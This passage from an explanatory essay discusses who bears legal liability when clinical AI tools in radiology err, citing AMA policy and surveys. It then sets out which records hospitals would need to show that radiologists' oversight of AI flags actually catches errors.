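
Physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI, according to the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), a summary of its annual survey. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

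On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also says the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the Association wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

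Such protection would address the pressure to accept doubtful flags, but it could leave some patients without compensation. In the juror experiments, the AI correctly flagged the bleed, so it was not defective. If the law also protected the radiologist who rejected the flag, the patient might have nobody to sue. This risk depends largely on whether the protection would cover every override or only those made with reasonable care.

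The word "defective" is also hard to apply to software that everyone knows will make mistakes. If a program's label lists a 15 percent miss rate for bleeds, one missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, but somebody still has to bear the cost of these ordinary errors.

In October, the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and objects to some contract terms through which vendors shift their legal costs to others, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The Association's separate guidance on AI that performs clinical functions suggests that accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.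 In radiology, the vendor usually sets the threshold for a flag, the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read, and the radiologist controls the final report. Holding only the radiologist liable would ignore the vendor's and hospital's decisions.

### Records that would show whether oversight works

A hospital that wants to show that its radiologists catch AI errors needs more than a count of overrides. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist's independent reading differed from the AI's on 132, and the radiologist then changed 80 of those readings to match the AI. Suppose those 80 included all 42 disagreements in which the AI was right. In the other 38, the radiologist replaced a correct reading with a wrong one. The 52 remaining overrides were all correct, so a count of overrides would not reveal those 38 errors.

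An auditor who reviewed only the overrides would find that every one was correct. But the final reports would correct 52 of the AI's 101 errors, whereas the radiologist had avoided 90 of them before seeing the AI output. The radiologist's total errors would still fall slightly, from 53 in the first readings to 49 in the final reports. To detect both effects, the hospital would have to compare first readings, final readings and outcomes.

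| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| AI output, software version and time of display | What the radiologist could have seen before signing |
| First reading, made without the AI | Whether they disagreed independently |
| Final report | Whether they changed their mind, and in which direction |
| Reason for an override | Whether they rejected the finding, its location or its importance |
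| Later tests and diagnoses | Who was right |

A hospital could record first readings for a random sample of scans and have experts review disputed ones, as Woznitza and colleagues did. It could limit the number of reviews for common, less serious findings. In the study, the experts advised a referral for suspected lung cancer for 672 X-rays, and 232 lung cancers were later diagnosed in that group. Another 57 were diagnosed among the 21,511 X-rays on which the experts had found nothing that needed action. Some of these 57 cancers may not have been visible on the X-rays, but a hospital that relied only on expert review of disputed scans would not know about them, or about errors that the radiologist and the AI both made.

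Records of how radiologists respond to AI flags could be used against them in court. Dismissing a correct flag after three seconds can look negligent, although the reviewer in the Dutch second-reading service spent about that long on each flag because most were obviously wrong. Radiologists who expect lawyers to read their reasons for rejecting flags may write stock phrases or accept flags they would otherwise reject.

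Deleting AI results might reduce this pressure, as the 2023 chest X-ray experiment suggests, but it would destroy the evidence needed to find errors. Many US states protect hospitals' internal quality reviews from use in malpractice suits, so a hospital might be able to keep the reasons for overrides in those reviews, separate from the patient's record. Whether that protection covers routine AI logs depends on state law and on why the hospital collected them.
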